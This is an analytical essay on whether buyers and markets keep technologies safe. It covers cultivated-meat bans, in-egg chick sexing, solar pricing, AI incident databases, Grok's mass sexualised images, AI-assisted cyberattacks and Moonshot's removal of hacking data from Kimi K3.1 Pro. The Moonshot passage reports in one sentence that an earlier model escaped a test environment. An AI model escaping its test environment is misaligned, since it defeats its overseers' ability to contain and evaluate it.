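Upside Foods argued that federal poultry law overrides Florida's ban on cultivated meat. In March 2026 a federal appeals court disagreed and compared the ban to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026). The Texas ban runs until September 2027. Texas Scorecard's *Federal Judge Lets Lawsuit Over Texas Lab Grown Meat Ban Proceed* reports that a judge has let a lawsuit against the ban proceed but left it in force in the meantime. The Institute for Justice, which represents the companies in that case, blames the ban on intense lobbying by the state's cattle industry. The European Union has not approved any cultivated meat.

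Only seven states have banned cultivated meat, and a ban would be harder to defend if the meat were cheap and popular. But those states acted when it had taken almost no business from ranchers, who would presumably fight harder if it began to. Cultivated meat may face less political opposition in countries where the livestock industry is less entrenched. Bollard notes that public universities in China now produce most new patents on cultivated meat.

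### Sexing eggs before they hatch

The egg industry offers a more encouraging example. Farmers once kept the same chickens for meat and eggs, but breeders then developed separate breeds for each. Males of the egg-laying breeds cannot lay and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries grind up or suffocate about 8 billion of them a year on the day they hatch.

In-egg sexing, also called in-ovo sexing, prevents this. A machine scans each egg, or tests a small sample from it, and the hatchery removes the male eggs early in incubation. By 2025 the method was used for 28% of laying hens in the European Union and had just reached the United States. Bollard says it has spared about 200 million chicks. He estimates that roughly $10 million of public and charitable money got it started. He guesses that venture capitalists put less than $10 million a year into all technology for treating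 farm animals better, compared with billions over several years for alternative proteins.

When Patel asked whether policy or mature technology had driven the change, Bollard said both. The German case shows how they interacted. In 2019 Germany's highest administrative court ruled that the low value of male chicks did not justify killing them, but let hatcheries continue until an alternative was available. Once machines were on sale, parliament banned the practice from the start of 2022, and France followed a year later. The bans would have forced farmers to raise millions of unprofitable cockerels if there had been no machines, and a German hatchery that bought a machine without a ban in place would have had to charge more for its hens than its rivals did.

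Sexing adds only a cent or two to the price of an egg, so some retailers might have demanded it anyway, and American producers have begun to use it without a ban. But Europe's large market developed around countries that had outlawed killing male chicks, so the bans probably did more to spread the invention than to create it.

Farms moved many hens out of cages without any comparable invention. Campaigners told large food companies that their customers already assumed the hens were not in cages, and most of the companies pledged to go cage-free. Some governments also passed laws restricting cages. The cage-free share of American hens rose from under 10% to 47%, although some companies are now trying to back out of their pledges.

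### When technological fixes succeed

The physicist Alvin Weinberg popularized the term "technological fix" in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). He argued that solving a social problem usually requires persuading a great many people to behave differently, and that people don't readily give up an immediate pleasure for a distant common good. He suggested that it may be easier to invent something that makes the persuasion unnecessary. One of his examples was the intrauterine device, which a woman has to choose only once, whereas she has to decide to take the pill every day.

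Weinberg sometimes misjudged technological fixes. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) reports that Weinberg considered cigarette filters obviously better than laws or health campaigns, though filters did little for smokers' health. But he claimed less for technological fixes than many of their later supporters have. He wrote that "Technology will never replace social engineering", that fixes tend to replace one social problem with another, and that perhaps their greatest value is to buy time.

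Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules in 2008 for telling which problems a fix can solve. They compared vaccination, which works even in a badly run health system, with the teaching of reading, where a century of research has produced no method that clearly beats the others. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, gives the rules in full. In plainer words:

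1. The technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine does, while a reading method depends on the teacher and the child.
2. People must be able to judge the results by measures that few of them dispute.
3. Research should improve a standard technique that already works, since it is much less likely to deliver if it has to start from nothing.

In-egg sexing does well on all three criteria. A hatchery that removes the male eggs has no male chicks to kill, anyone can count the result, and the machines use established methods such as magnetic resonance imaging and genetic tests. Cultivated meat does worse because it helps animals only if people eat it instead of ordinary meat, and because growing tissue by the tonne is a new industry.

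Sarewitz and Nelson also observed that a good fix lets people keep the differing values and interests that block other solutions. This observation explains the bans better than the three rules do. Egg farmers can keep selling eggs after adopting in-egg sexing, but cultivated meat would put ranchers out of business if it succeeded.

### Climate promises and cheap solar power

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar prediction about the climate in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, writing that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace with the help of AI. Critics replied that people already have many of the machines they need, and that the harder work is to build power lines, win permits and overcome opposition from companies that profit from fossil fuels. They also pointed out that AI data centres use a great deal of electricity.

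The optimists' best evidence is the price of solar panels, which fell from about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to less than 40 cents in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. The price dropped by roughly 20% each time the total number of panels ever installed doubled, so ten doublings cut it to about a tenth. Cheap clean power also avoids an argument about who should make sacrifices. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains the reasoning that if clean technology costs less than dirty fuel, every country will want it and there is no burden to share.

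However, somebody had to buy solar panels while they were expensive. Space agencies did so in the early years. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and China later supported its manufacturers. An ordinary buyer had no reason to pay extra so that strangers could have cheaper panels twenty years later. The fall in price is strong evidence that technology can make a hard political problem much easier, but weak evidence that it will do so without government support. Cheaper panels have not yet solved the problem either, since emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025.

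Solar power also shows how hard it is to pick the right fix in advance. Hill writes in *Three rules for technological fixes* that Sarewitz and Nelson applied their own rules to climate change and favoured research on removing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Since then, solar power has become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, while capturing carbon dioxide from the air remains expensive and rare.

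A supporter of cultivated meat could reasonably ask for the decades of subsidy that solar power received. Even with that subsidy, cultivated meat would be harder to get people to adopt. Electricity is the same whatever produces it, so a household does not have to like solar power to use it, but people can refuse a chicken substitute at every meal.

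## Who is harmed in recorded AI incidents

AI can harm its users or other people. A chatbot can mislead the person using it, for example, or help that person swindle a stranger. This makes AI harder to classify than chicken farming, where the harm clearly falls on the chickens rather than the buyers. Whether users bear the harm of AI depends on how often each kind of case happens, which researchers have tried to estimate by counting incidents.

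### How an incident gets into a database

An AI incident database is a public list of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Similar records have long existed in aviation and computer security. Sean McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) because people who build AI had no formal way to learn from each other's failures. Volunteers and researchers submit events to the database, and editors review them. Its *Editorial and Research Guide* distinguishes the developer that built or supplied the technology, the deployer that put it to use, and the parties harmed. A second list, the AIAAIC Repository, also relies on human reviewers and covers algorithms and automation as well as AI.

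The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles a third list automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the list uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.

All three lists depend on the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) warns that they are not a complete count of the faults that organisations find and fix privately. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) reviewed 202 privacy and ethics incidents and found that firms and users rarely report incidents themselves. Journalists are more likely to cover a faked video of a film star than an employee who follows bad advice from a chatbot. News coverage therefore probably makes harm to outsiders look somewhat more common, relative to harm to users, than it is.

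### Users and everyone else

The most direct evidence on who bears the harm comes from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by hand and kept the 499 incidents in which a system that generates text, images, audio or video was at fault. They left out the OECD's list because no person reviews its entries.

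Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest separately and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident they recorded the kind of output, up to two harmed parties, up to two harms, and every contributing failure. They counted a party as interacting with the system only if it did so directly and intentionally. This group includes the system's developers, deployers and users, whether individuals or organisations. The other group is everyone else, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake video, a magazine swamped with machine-written stories, or society at large.

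The overwhelming majority of the incidents harmed people or groups who had not interacted with the system. Li and colleagues chart this split without exact percentages, but they give figures for the largest categories of harm. The largest was harm to autonomy, with 178 cases, mostly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. All but one of these fell on individuals or organisations other than the user, and all but one of the 106 political and economic harms fell on society. Only damage to reputation, such as Microsoft suffered from its chatbot Tay, tended to fall on those who used or supplied the system.

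The researchers also sorted the incidents by what had gone wrong. An incident can appear in more than one row:

| Where the failure lay | Incidents | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and testing | 118 | Hallucination, or false claims presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problems with how developers collected and used data (86) |
| Release | 9 | A use the developer did not foresee (6) |

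Malicious use played a part in about 40% of the incidents. In these cases the user wants the harm, or wants something that requires it, such as a victim's money. Making the product more reliable does not discourage such a user and may help them. Garfinkel worried most about this kind of harm, which comes from technology that works properly.

Hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm to those who used or supplied the system. Several people have given courts false information that a chatbot generated, and a Canadian lawyer received a reprimand for doing so. Such users learn of the problem fairly soon and have good reason to demand a better product or check its answers, so the argument for leaving safety to the market works reasonably well for them.

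Market pressure works badly for people harmed by AI they did not choose to use. Li and colleagues conclude that users can now get the benefits of generative AI while taking on relatively little of its risk, and that people who did not choose it experience most of the harm. Those people have to rely on slow and indirect remedies, such as suing a developer over its use of their writing, so developers have little incentive to protect them. Li and colleagues think outside authorities will probably have to reward developers for protecting non-users or require them to do so. Warning labels in an app also don't help people who never open it.

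*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 AI incidents and 4,743 reports about them, and found that being able to identify who was responsible did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly.

Some of the coding rules in the 499-incident study may have enlarged the majority. If an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe. They judged severity partly by the scale of the harmed party, which favours harm to society over harm to a single user. They also assumed the worst when a report did not say whether anyone had suffered. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. But the majority is so large that these rules would have to account for a great many cases to overturn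 it.

A more serious problem is that the study counts every incident once, however bad it was. Each of the five deaths it includes has the same weight as a fraudulent advertisement. Weighting incidents by severity is difficult because curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same event differently, as *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) points out. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which does rate severity, recorded a significant rise over two years in medium- and high-severity incidents that involved malicious actors and harmed more than 1,000 people. Deliberate harm to others evidently includes large cases as well as small ones.

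The counts also leave out ordinary use, so they cannot be used to estimate how risky an hour with a chatbot is or whether AI does more good than harm. But the argument about buyers depends on how the harm is divided between users and others, and the incidents do provide evidence about that.

### An earlier study found the opposite

In 2024 Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues published *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, an analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. They used language models to classify each incident by the type of harm, its origin and who suffered it. Li and colleagues report that the vast majority of these incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and that most of the harm was not malicious.

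Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, arguing that generative AI harms different people, in different ways, than earlier AI did. According to TIME, the systems that appeared most often in recorded incidents before 2023 included self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation software. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video, in which AI fakes a real person's appearance, have outnumbered all three combined. A shift that large could easily move much of the recorded harm from users to outsiders.

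Their other evidence, a study of speech generators by Wiebke Hutiri and colleagues, is weaker. It also found that most harm fell on people other than the user, but it annotated only 35 incidents, according to an overview in the preprint by Li and colleagues. Speech generators are also a poor guide to generative AI in general, because a tool that can copy a stranger's voice is unusually well suited to impersonation.

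The older systems don't fit the explanation very well either, because they can also harm people who never chose to use them. Police facial recognition can identify the wrong person, and a self-driving car can hit a pedestrian. If such incidents dominated the earlier years, those years should also include plenty of harm to outsiders.

The two studies may simply have used different rules for who counts as an outsider. Vei and colleagues mention a Dutch system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Those families dealt with the system directly in a sense, so a language model might well classify them as interacting with it. Under the stricter rule, which requires people to interact intentionally, they would probably count as outsiders.

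Different definitions seem to explain part of the difference between the two studies. Both found harm to autonomy more often than any other kind. In the 499 generative incidents it almost never fell on the user, but in the older set it must often have fallen on the person interacting with the system, since nearly all the harm did. So either the studies counted different events as harm to autonomy, or their coders had different ideas of who was interacting with the system.

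To settle the matter, someone would have to code both sets of incidents by the same rules. The finding about generative AI doesn't depend on the answer, because people read each report and applied a clear definition. The claim that older AI mainly harmed its users is much less certain. For the argument about buyers, the families in the Netherlands were third parties, because the government chose the system and the families could not refuse it.

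### Children, and harms that are not events

Children are harder to classify as users or outsiders. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly could have. Most came from the OECD's list. The incidents involve systems that recommend videos and posts as well as systems that generate them.

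The largest category, with 475 incidents, was harm to a child's dignity and identity, mainly sexualisation (316) and sexual exploitation (131). In many of these cases, other people used AI to make images of a child who had never used the tool. Psychological harm was next, with 409 incidents, including compulsive use (79), self-harm (69) and worsening health (66). In these cases the child was more likely to be using the product. Jiao and colleagues did not count users and non-users separately, but judging by these categories, the split between them was probably more even than among the 499 generative incidents.

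Even a child who uses a product is often not the person whose choice the market argument relies on. Someone else has often accepted the terms and set up the system, and would have to make any complaint. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapon-detection system that the school had chosen mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

Jiao and colleagues also assigned each incident one main failure. This was how an organisation designed, deployed or governed the product around children in 779 incidents, misuse in 297, and the model's technical behaviour in 196. The coders agreed only moderately about these causes, so the researchers treat the figures as provisional. If the figures are roughly right, a developer could greatly improve its model's technical behaviour without preventing most of these harms.

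The study of 499 generative incidents contains one case of addiction and one of over-reliance. This is very weak evidence that such harms are rare. Both databases it used define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition also requires the event to be sudden. A teenager spending a little more time with a chatbot each month would not count as an incident under either definition.

Compulsive use appears more often in the study of children partly because that study covers social media feeds, and perhaps also because it draws on lawsuits and regulators' actions. A slow harm usually stays out of the record until somebody sues over it. Jiao and colleagues warn that acute events are more likely to be reported than dependence and other harms that build up in private.

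The incident counts are good evidence that generative AI does a lot of harm to outsiders, but they cannot show that users are safe. A database of cigarette incidents compiled from newspapers in 1930 would have listed many house fires and hardly any lung cancer, and a reader might have concluded that smoking mainly endangered the neighbours. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility for AI. They expect that addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking may fall largely on users and could change the balance of harm between users and outsiders over time.

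### Which harms companies report to investors

Harm to outsiders might still restrain a firm if it led to a fine, a lawsuit or lost sales. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. Their filings are therefore an indirect record of which AI harms they expect to cost them money.

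In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with 9,001 incidents from all three databases, dating from January 2016 to September 2026. They used language models to sort both the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against a human coder's labels, which mostly matched. For 1,901 incidents, a company that supplied or deployed the system filed reports both before and after the incident.

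In half of these incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next report. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news, and the concentration of power.

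Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about harmful content. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or afterwards.

The proportion also varied with who was harmed:

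| Who the incident harmed | Incidents whose type of risk the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
| Individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Groups of people | 53% |
| Society | 78% |

The first row mixes users with third parties, so the table cannot show directly whether harm to users is more likely to reach the filings. But it fits the explanation that a particular person can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, while a slightly worse-informed public can do none of these effectively. Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often described it as a danger to themselves. In 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety and limitations of AI systems, the relevant passages named only the company as a victim.

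Fraud is an exception to the rule that identifiable victims get noticed. In 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation, companies never disclosed the relevant risk. The victims of a fake advertisement on Facebook know they have lost money, but American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post, so the platform rarely bears the loss.

A company that lists many AI risks will match some incidents by chance. Allmendinger and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents 1,000 times. Chance alone would have produced advance warnings for 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. Companies had actually warned of 62% and 1%. The gap between system failures and social harms depends partly on how finely the risks are sorted. With seven broad categories instead of 24, companies failed to disclose 58% of social harms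 and 33% of system failures, a much smaller but still large gap.

Disclosure has improved quickly in some areas. Companies missed 85% of incidents involving discrimination or toxic content against groups before 2024, and only 3% since. For social system harms, the share missed fell only from 99% to 96%. Little of the improvement came from companies learning from their own accidents. When a company began to disclose a new type of risk, it had experienced an incident of that type in the previous year only 6% of the time. Most companies started disclosing risks after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when public discussion of the dangers of AI grew quickly.

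Some companies changed a product after an incident. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's facial recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes like these to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

The filings show only what companies told investors, so a harm might cost a company money without appearing in them. For a firm as large as Amazon or Apple, a single injury or malfunction may be too small to mention. The comparison also leaves out companies that did not file such reports, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

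Above all, the incidents that the researchers could match to filings leave out most deliberate misuse. Misuse accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones. In 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the records list no organisation that supplied or deployed the system. The victims may not know whose product was used against them.

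## Fake sexual images and AI-assisted hacking: harm to others as the purpose of use

Around New Year 2026, sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spread across Musk's social media platform, X. Their source was obvious because users asked for them in public posts and Grok posted them in reply.

People who used AI to make fake sexual images wanted something that harmed others, so a safeguard against that harm would have made the product worse for its users. The same is true of criminals who use AI to break into a company's network. A faster and cheaper product helps both groups do more harm.

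### Grok and the pictures of real people

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for making and editing images, according to a lawsuit covered in Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). By the end of the month, users were sending Grok's account on X huge numbers of requests to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson describe in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

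The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. CCDH extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok generated in that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised.

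Because the sample was so large, chance could shift the 3 million by only about 30,000 in either direction. The figure for children is based on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so it could be off by about a fifth. There is more uncertainty about what the pictures show, because CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear and did not look at users' prompts. Some pictures may show invented people or people who had agreed. If only one in ten showed a real person who had not agreed, that would still be 300,000 pictures in 11 days.

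Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. This is roughly consistent with CCDH's estimate, given the nine-day period and the exclusion of men and children.

xAI had put very little effort into preventing this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

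As Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans and other governments opened investigations, the company limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying users. This probably reduced the number of pictures and made their makers easier to identify, but according to the lawsuit, the change "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January X restricted the feature itself, though Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such pictures still on the platform.

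### Which pressures moved the company

The wording of X's January promise suggests that the law mattered most. X said Grok would stop undressing images of real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A company that mainly wanted to protect the people in the pictures would have had no reason to limit the promise to those places. Two days earlier, Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, had announced a formal investigation, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

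The effect of public anger is hard to separate from the effect of the law, because the anger helped to prompt the investigations. But people had been complaining for about two weeks before X restricted the feature.

Users gave the company much less reason to stop, because many of them wanted the pictures. Some of the women in the pictures also used X and could have closed their accounts in protest. Unlike a passenger who avoids an airline they distrust, these women would not have protected themselves by leaving, because other people could still have edited photographs of them.

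Advertisers had less influence over X than over most platforms because many large ones had already left after Musk bought the company in 2022, though some had returned. In 2024 X sued some of the advertisers that had left, alleging an illegal boycott.

In January, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which would have immediately cut off most new phone users. Both apps stayed available that month, whatever the two companies told xAI in private.

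### Why other developers had blocked such images

Virginia argues in its lawsuit that most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent people from making sexualised images. This is one side's claim, and determined users get around many safeguards, but no other large developer faced a scandal on this scale.

The other developers mostly protected strangers, who paid them nothing. They benefited mainly by avoiding the bans, investigations and lawsuits that xAI has since faced. Many of them also sell to schools and employers, which presumably don't want to be seen paying for a product that makes fake sexual images of people. The market therefore supplied safety of a kind, but much of it depends on what governments might do to a careless firm.

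The careful developers also gave up some customers, and xAI tried to attract them. From the start, it had marketed Grok as a tool that would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Virginia's attorney general says xAI removed standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. If so, xAI had fallen behind its rivals, and their caution gave it an easy way to stand out.

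French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy over the pictures to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites. This is only a suspicion, but it is a reminder that bad publicity does not always hurt a firm.

Competition between airlines is less dangerous than competition between AI developers because a passenger who picks a careful airline is safe even if other airlines are careless. A woman whose photograph is online depends on every AI developer being careful. Even if ten developers refuse to let users make fake nude images of her, a user can still make one with the eleventh developer's product if that developer allows it.

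### Suing the users and suing the company

The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames the users. It says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that people who try to create such material should face prosecution. In July 2026 it filed its first lawsuit against a user, a South Carolina man who allegedly made child sexual abuse material with Grok (Stanciuc, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026). At the time, other plaintiffs were arguing in court that xAI itself was responsible.

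With punishment, the users who made the choice bear the consequences. This works if the authorities can find them, but no authority can realistically pursue the makers of hundreds of thousands of pictures one by one. A change to Grok, however, affects all its users at once.

On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. Virginia is seeking any profits the companies made from breaking the law, plus $2,500 for each wilful violation, which would total $25 million for 10,000 proven violations. Both states sued under consumer protection laws, so Virginia argues that the companies misled consumers about safeguards against exposure to sexualised images. A law about deceiving customers is poorly suited to the injury of the women in the pictures, who may never have used Grok.

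The European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for risks in their own services and reduce them. X has published three annual reports under this law without mentioning Grok as a risk, so a platform that assesses itself evidently has some freedom to leave out its most dangerous product. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

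An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in the same week. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help more than enforcing existing ones, and says the American government is pressing European regulators to enforce the existing rules less.

In Britain, Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British privacy law, also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. These procedures protect companies from hasty judgments, but they are much slower than a tool that produced millions of pictures in less than two weeks.

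### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining software meant for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said the weaknesses they exploited were not new.

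According to Martin, the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using one of the tools the NCSC named. Attackers reportedly used the same tool to break into the European Commission's systems in October.

The evidence for the rise is recent. Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that, as late as 3 November, experts had not seen an increase in attacks to match the number of software flaws that AI was uncovering. This may be because information from victims took some weeks to reach the authorities.

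*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the British attacks put services out of action and others left intruders with a foothold inside a network. The attacked organisation pays for repairs, but its customers also suffer if a service stops or a thief copies their records.

Lower costs can make an attack worthwhile even if AI is no better than a person at breaking in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and that a success brings the attacker $5,000 and costs the victims $100,000. An attempt is worth $5 to the attacker on average. If it takes $50 of a skilled person's time, the attacker would lose money. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $1, the attacker gains an average of $4 per attempt and the victims lose $100. A million attempts would earn the attackers $4 million and cost the victims $100 million.

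The AI developer earns at most $1 from each of these attempts and has good reason to refuse the business. Anthropic based one misuse report on 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity. But banned users can go to a reseller or download an open model, as the attackers in the NCSC's statement did.

Organisations can buy protection against AI-assisted hacking, unlike the women in Grok's pictures. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the current attacks are easy to detect. This is a point in favour of leaving safety to the market, because the organisations at risk pay for at least part of the damage and can take steps to prevent it.

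The NCSC warns in *Cyber chief* (2026) that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed. Managers who left old weaknesses unfixed used to save money, usually without consequences, because a forgotten weakness might go unnoticed for years. Attackers with AI can now find the same weakness in minutes. Managers will probably spend more on security once they realise this, but their savings have already left other people's data at risk.

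### Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had to decide how much hacking ability to give away when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its files and run or modify it. Moonshot cannot recall those copies or see what people do with them, so it has to put its own safeguards in place before release.

Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks but kept general programming skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It then compared the model with a similar version that it had trained without these cuts. The test was its own, and involved finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives scores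 for Moonshot's previous model and for a rival open model:

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still far better at hacking than the previous one, because Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

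Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The scores fit this aim, since the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released version does not. But the decision may have protected few people, because a hacker who wants the strongest free tool can download DeepSeek's model instead, and a skilled one could try to train the missing abilities back into Moonshot's.

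The decision probably lost Moonshot little business. Few customers choose a model for its skill at breaking into software, although some security firms might. Many more buyers care about coding, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Moonshot may well have cared about the victims of hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of the cuts frank and unusual for a product launch. But Moonshot also had selfish reasons to make them. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August its previous model had attracted scrutiny after escaping from a test environment. A reputation for helping hackers would have given its critics in Washington another argument against it.

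China had also proposed export controls the week before the launch. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restrict tools that use AI to find flaws. It came too late to influence the training decisions unless Moonshot knew of it in advance, but the company may have expected such rules. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much each motive counted. At the least, Moonshot accepted a small loss that made strangers safer when two governments were putting pressure on it, which a firm that cared only about its customers' wishes would not have done.

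### Whether AI helps defenders more

Moonshot also argues that open models improve security because they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. There is good evidence that AI can help with this. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, says AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

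Defenders also have some advantages over attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens in them. They also outnumber attackers. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems, investigate suspicious activity and respond to attacks, and predicts that organisations that prepare now can keep an advantage.

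Tools that undress people in photographs have no defensive use, so the EU could ban them outright without depriving victims of any protection. A similar ban on AI that finds software flaws would also take a useful tool away from the people who fix those flaws.

For now, attackers seem to be gaining more from AI than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) covers a post by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that explains why. An AI agent that attacks a system gets a clear signal when it succeeds and can fail with little consequence. A defending agent has no equally clear sign of success, and it works on equipment that people are using. A bad repair can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attack can, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it. Chismon concludes that organisations cannot wait for automated defences and should keep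 improving their security in the traditional way.

Counting fixes also overstates how much safer people are. After the Linux developers repair a flaw, attackers can still exploit it on any machine whose owner has not installed the repair.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an American expert review, likewise predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term. It says AI could make defences fundamentally stronger in the longer term if investment and coordination continue. These are expert judgments, because no widely accepted method exists for measuring AI's abilities in attack and defence. But the British and American experts give similar reasons, and the attacks since September fit their prediction.

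Who pays for security work will partly determine whether defenders eventually gain more from AI than attackers do. The National Academies compare the situation with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organisations connected their computers to the internet much faster than they secured them. Security improved only after major break-ins led to better software practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance.

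## Companion chatbots: when the user is the one harmed

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a lover or a fictional character, and it is most likely to hurt the person talking to it. The argument about buyers should therefore work better here than for fake sexual images or hacking, where users want the harm. Users who get hurt should leave, and the company should lose money until it changes the product. Character.AI, for years one of the best-known companion apps, lost a lot of money and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, but it is much less clear that it failed because it had hurt people.

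### How Character.AI worked and earned money

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, both researchers at Google, left in 2021 to found Character.AI. Users chat with characters such as Harry Potter or an anime heroine, or create their own by describing a personality, a background and a way of speaking. A language model generates the character's replies.

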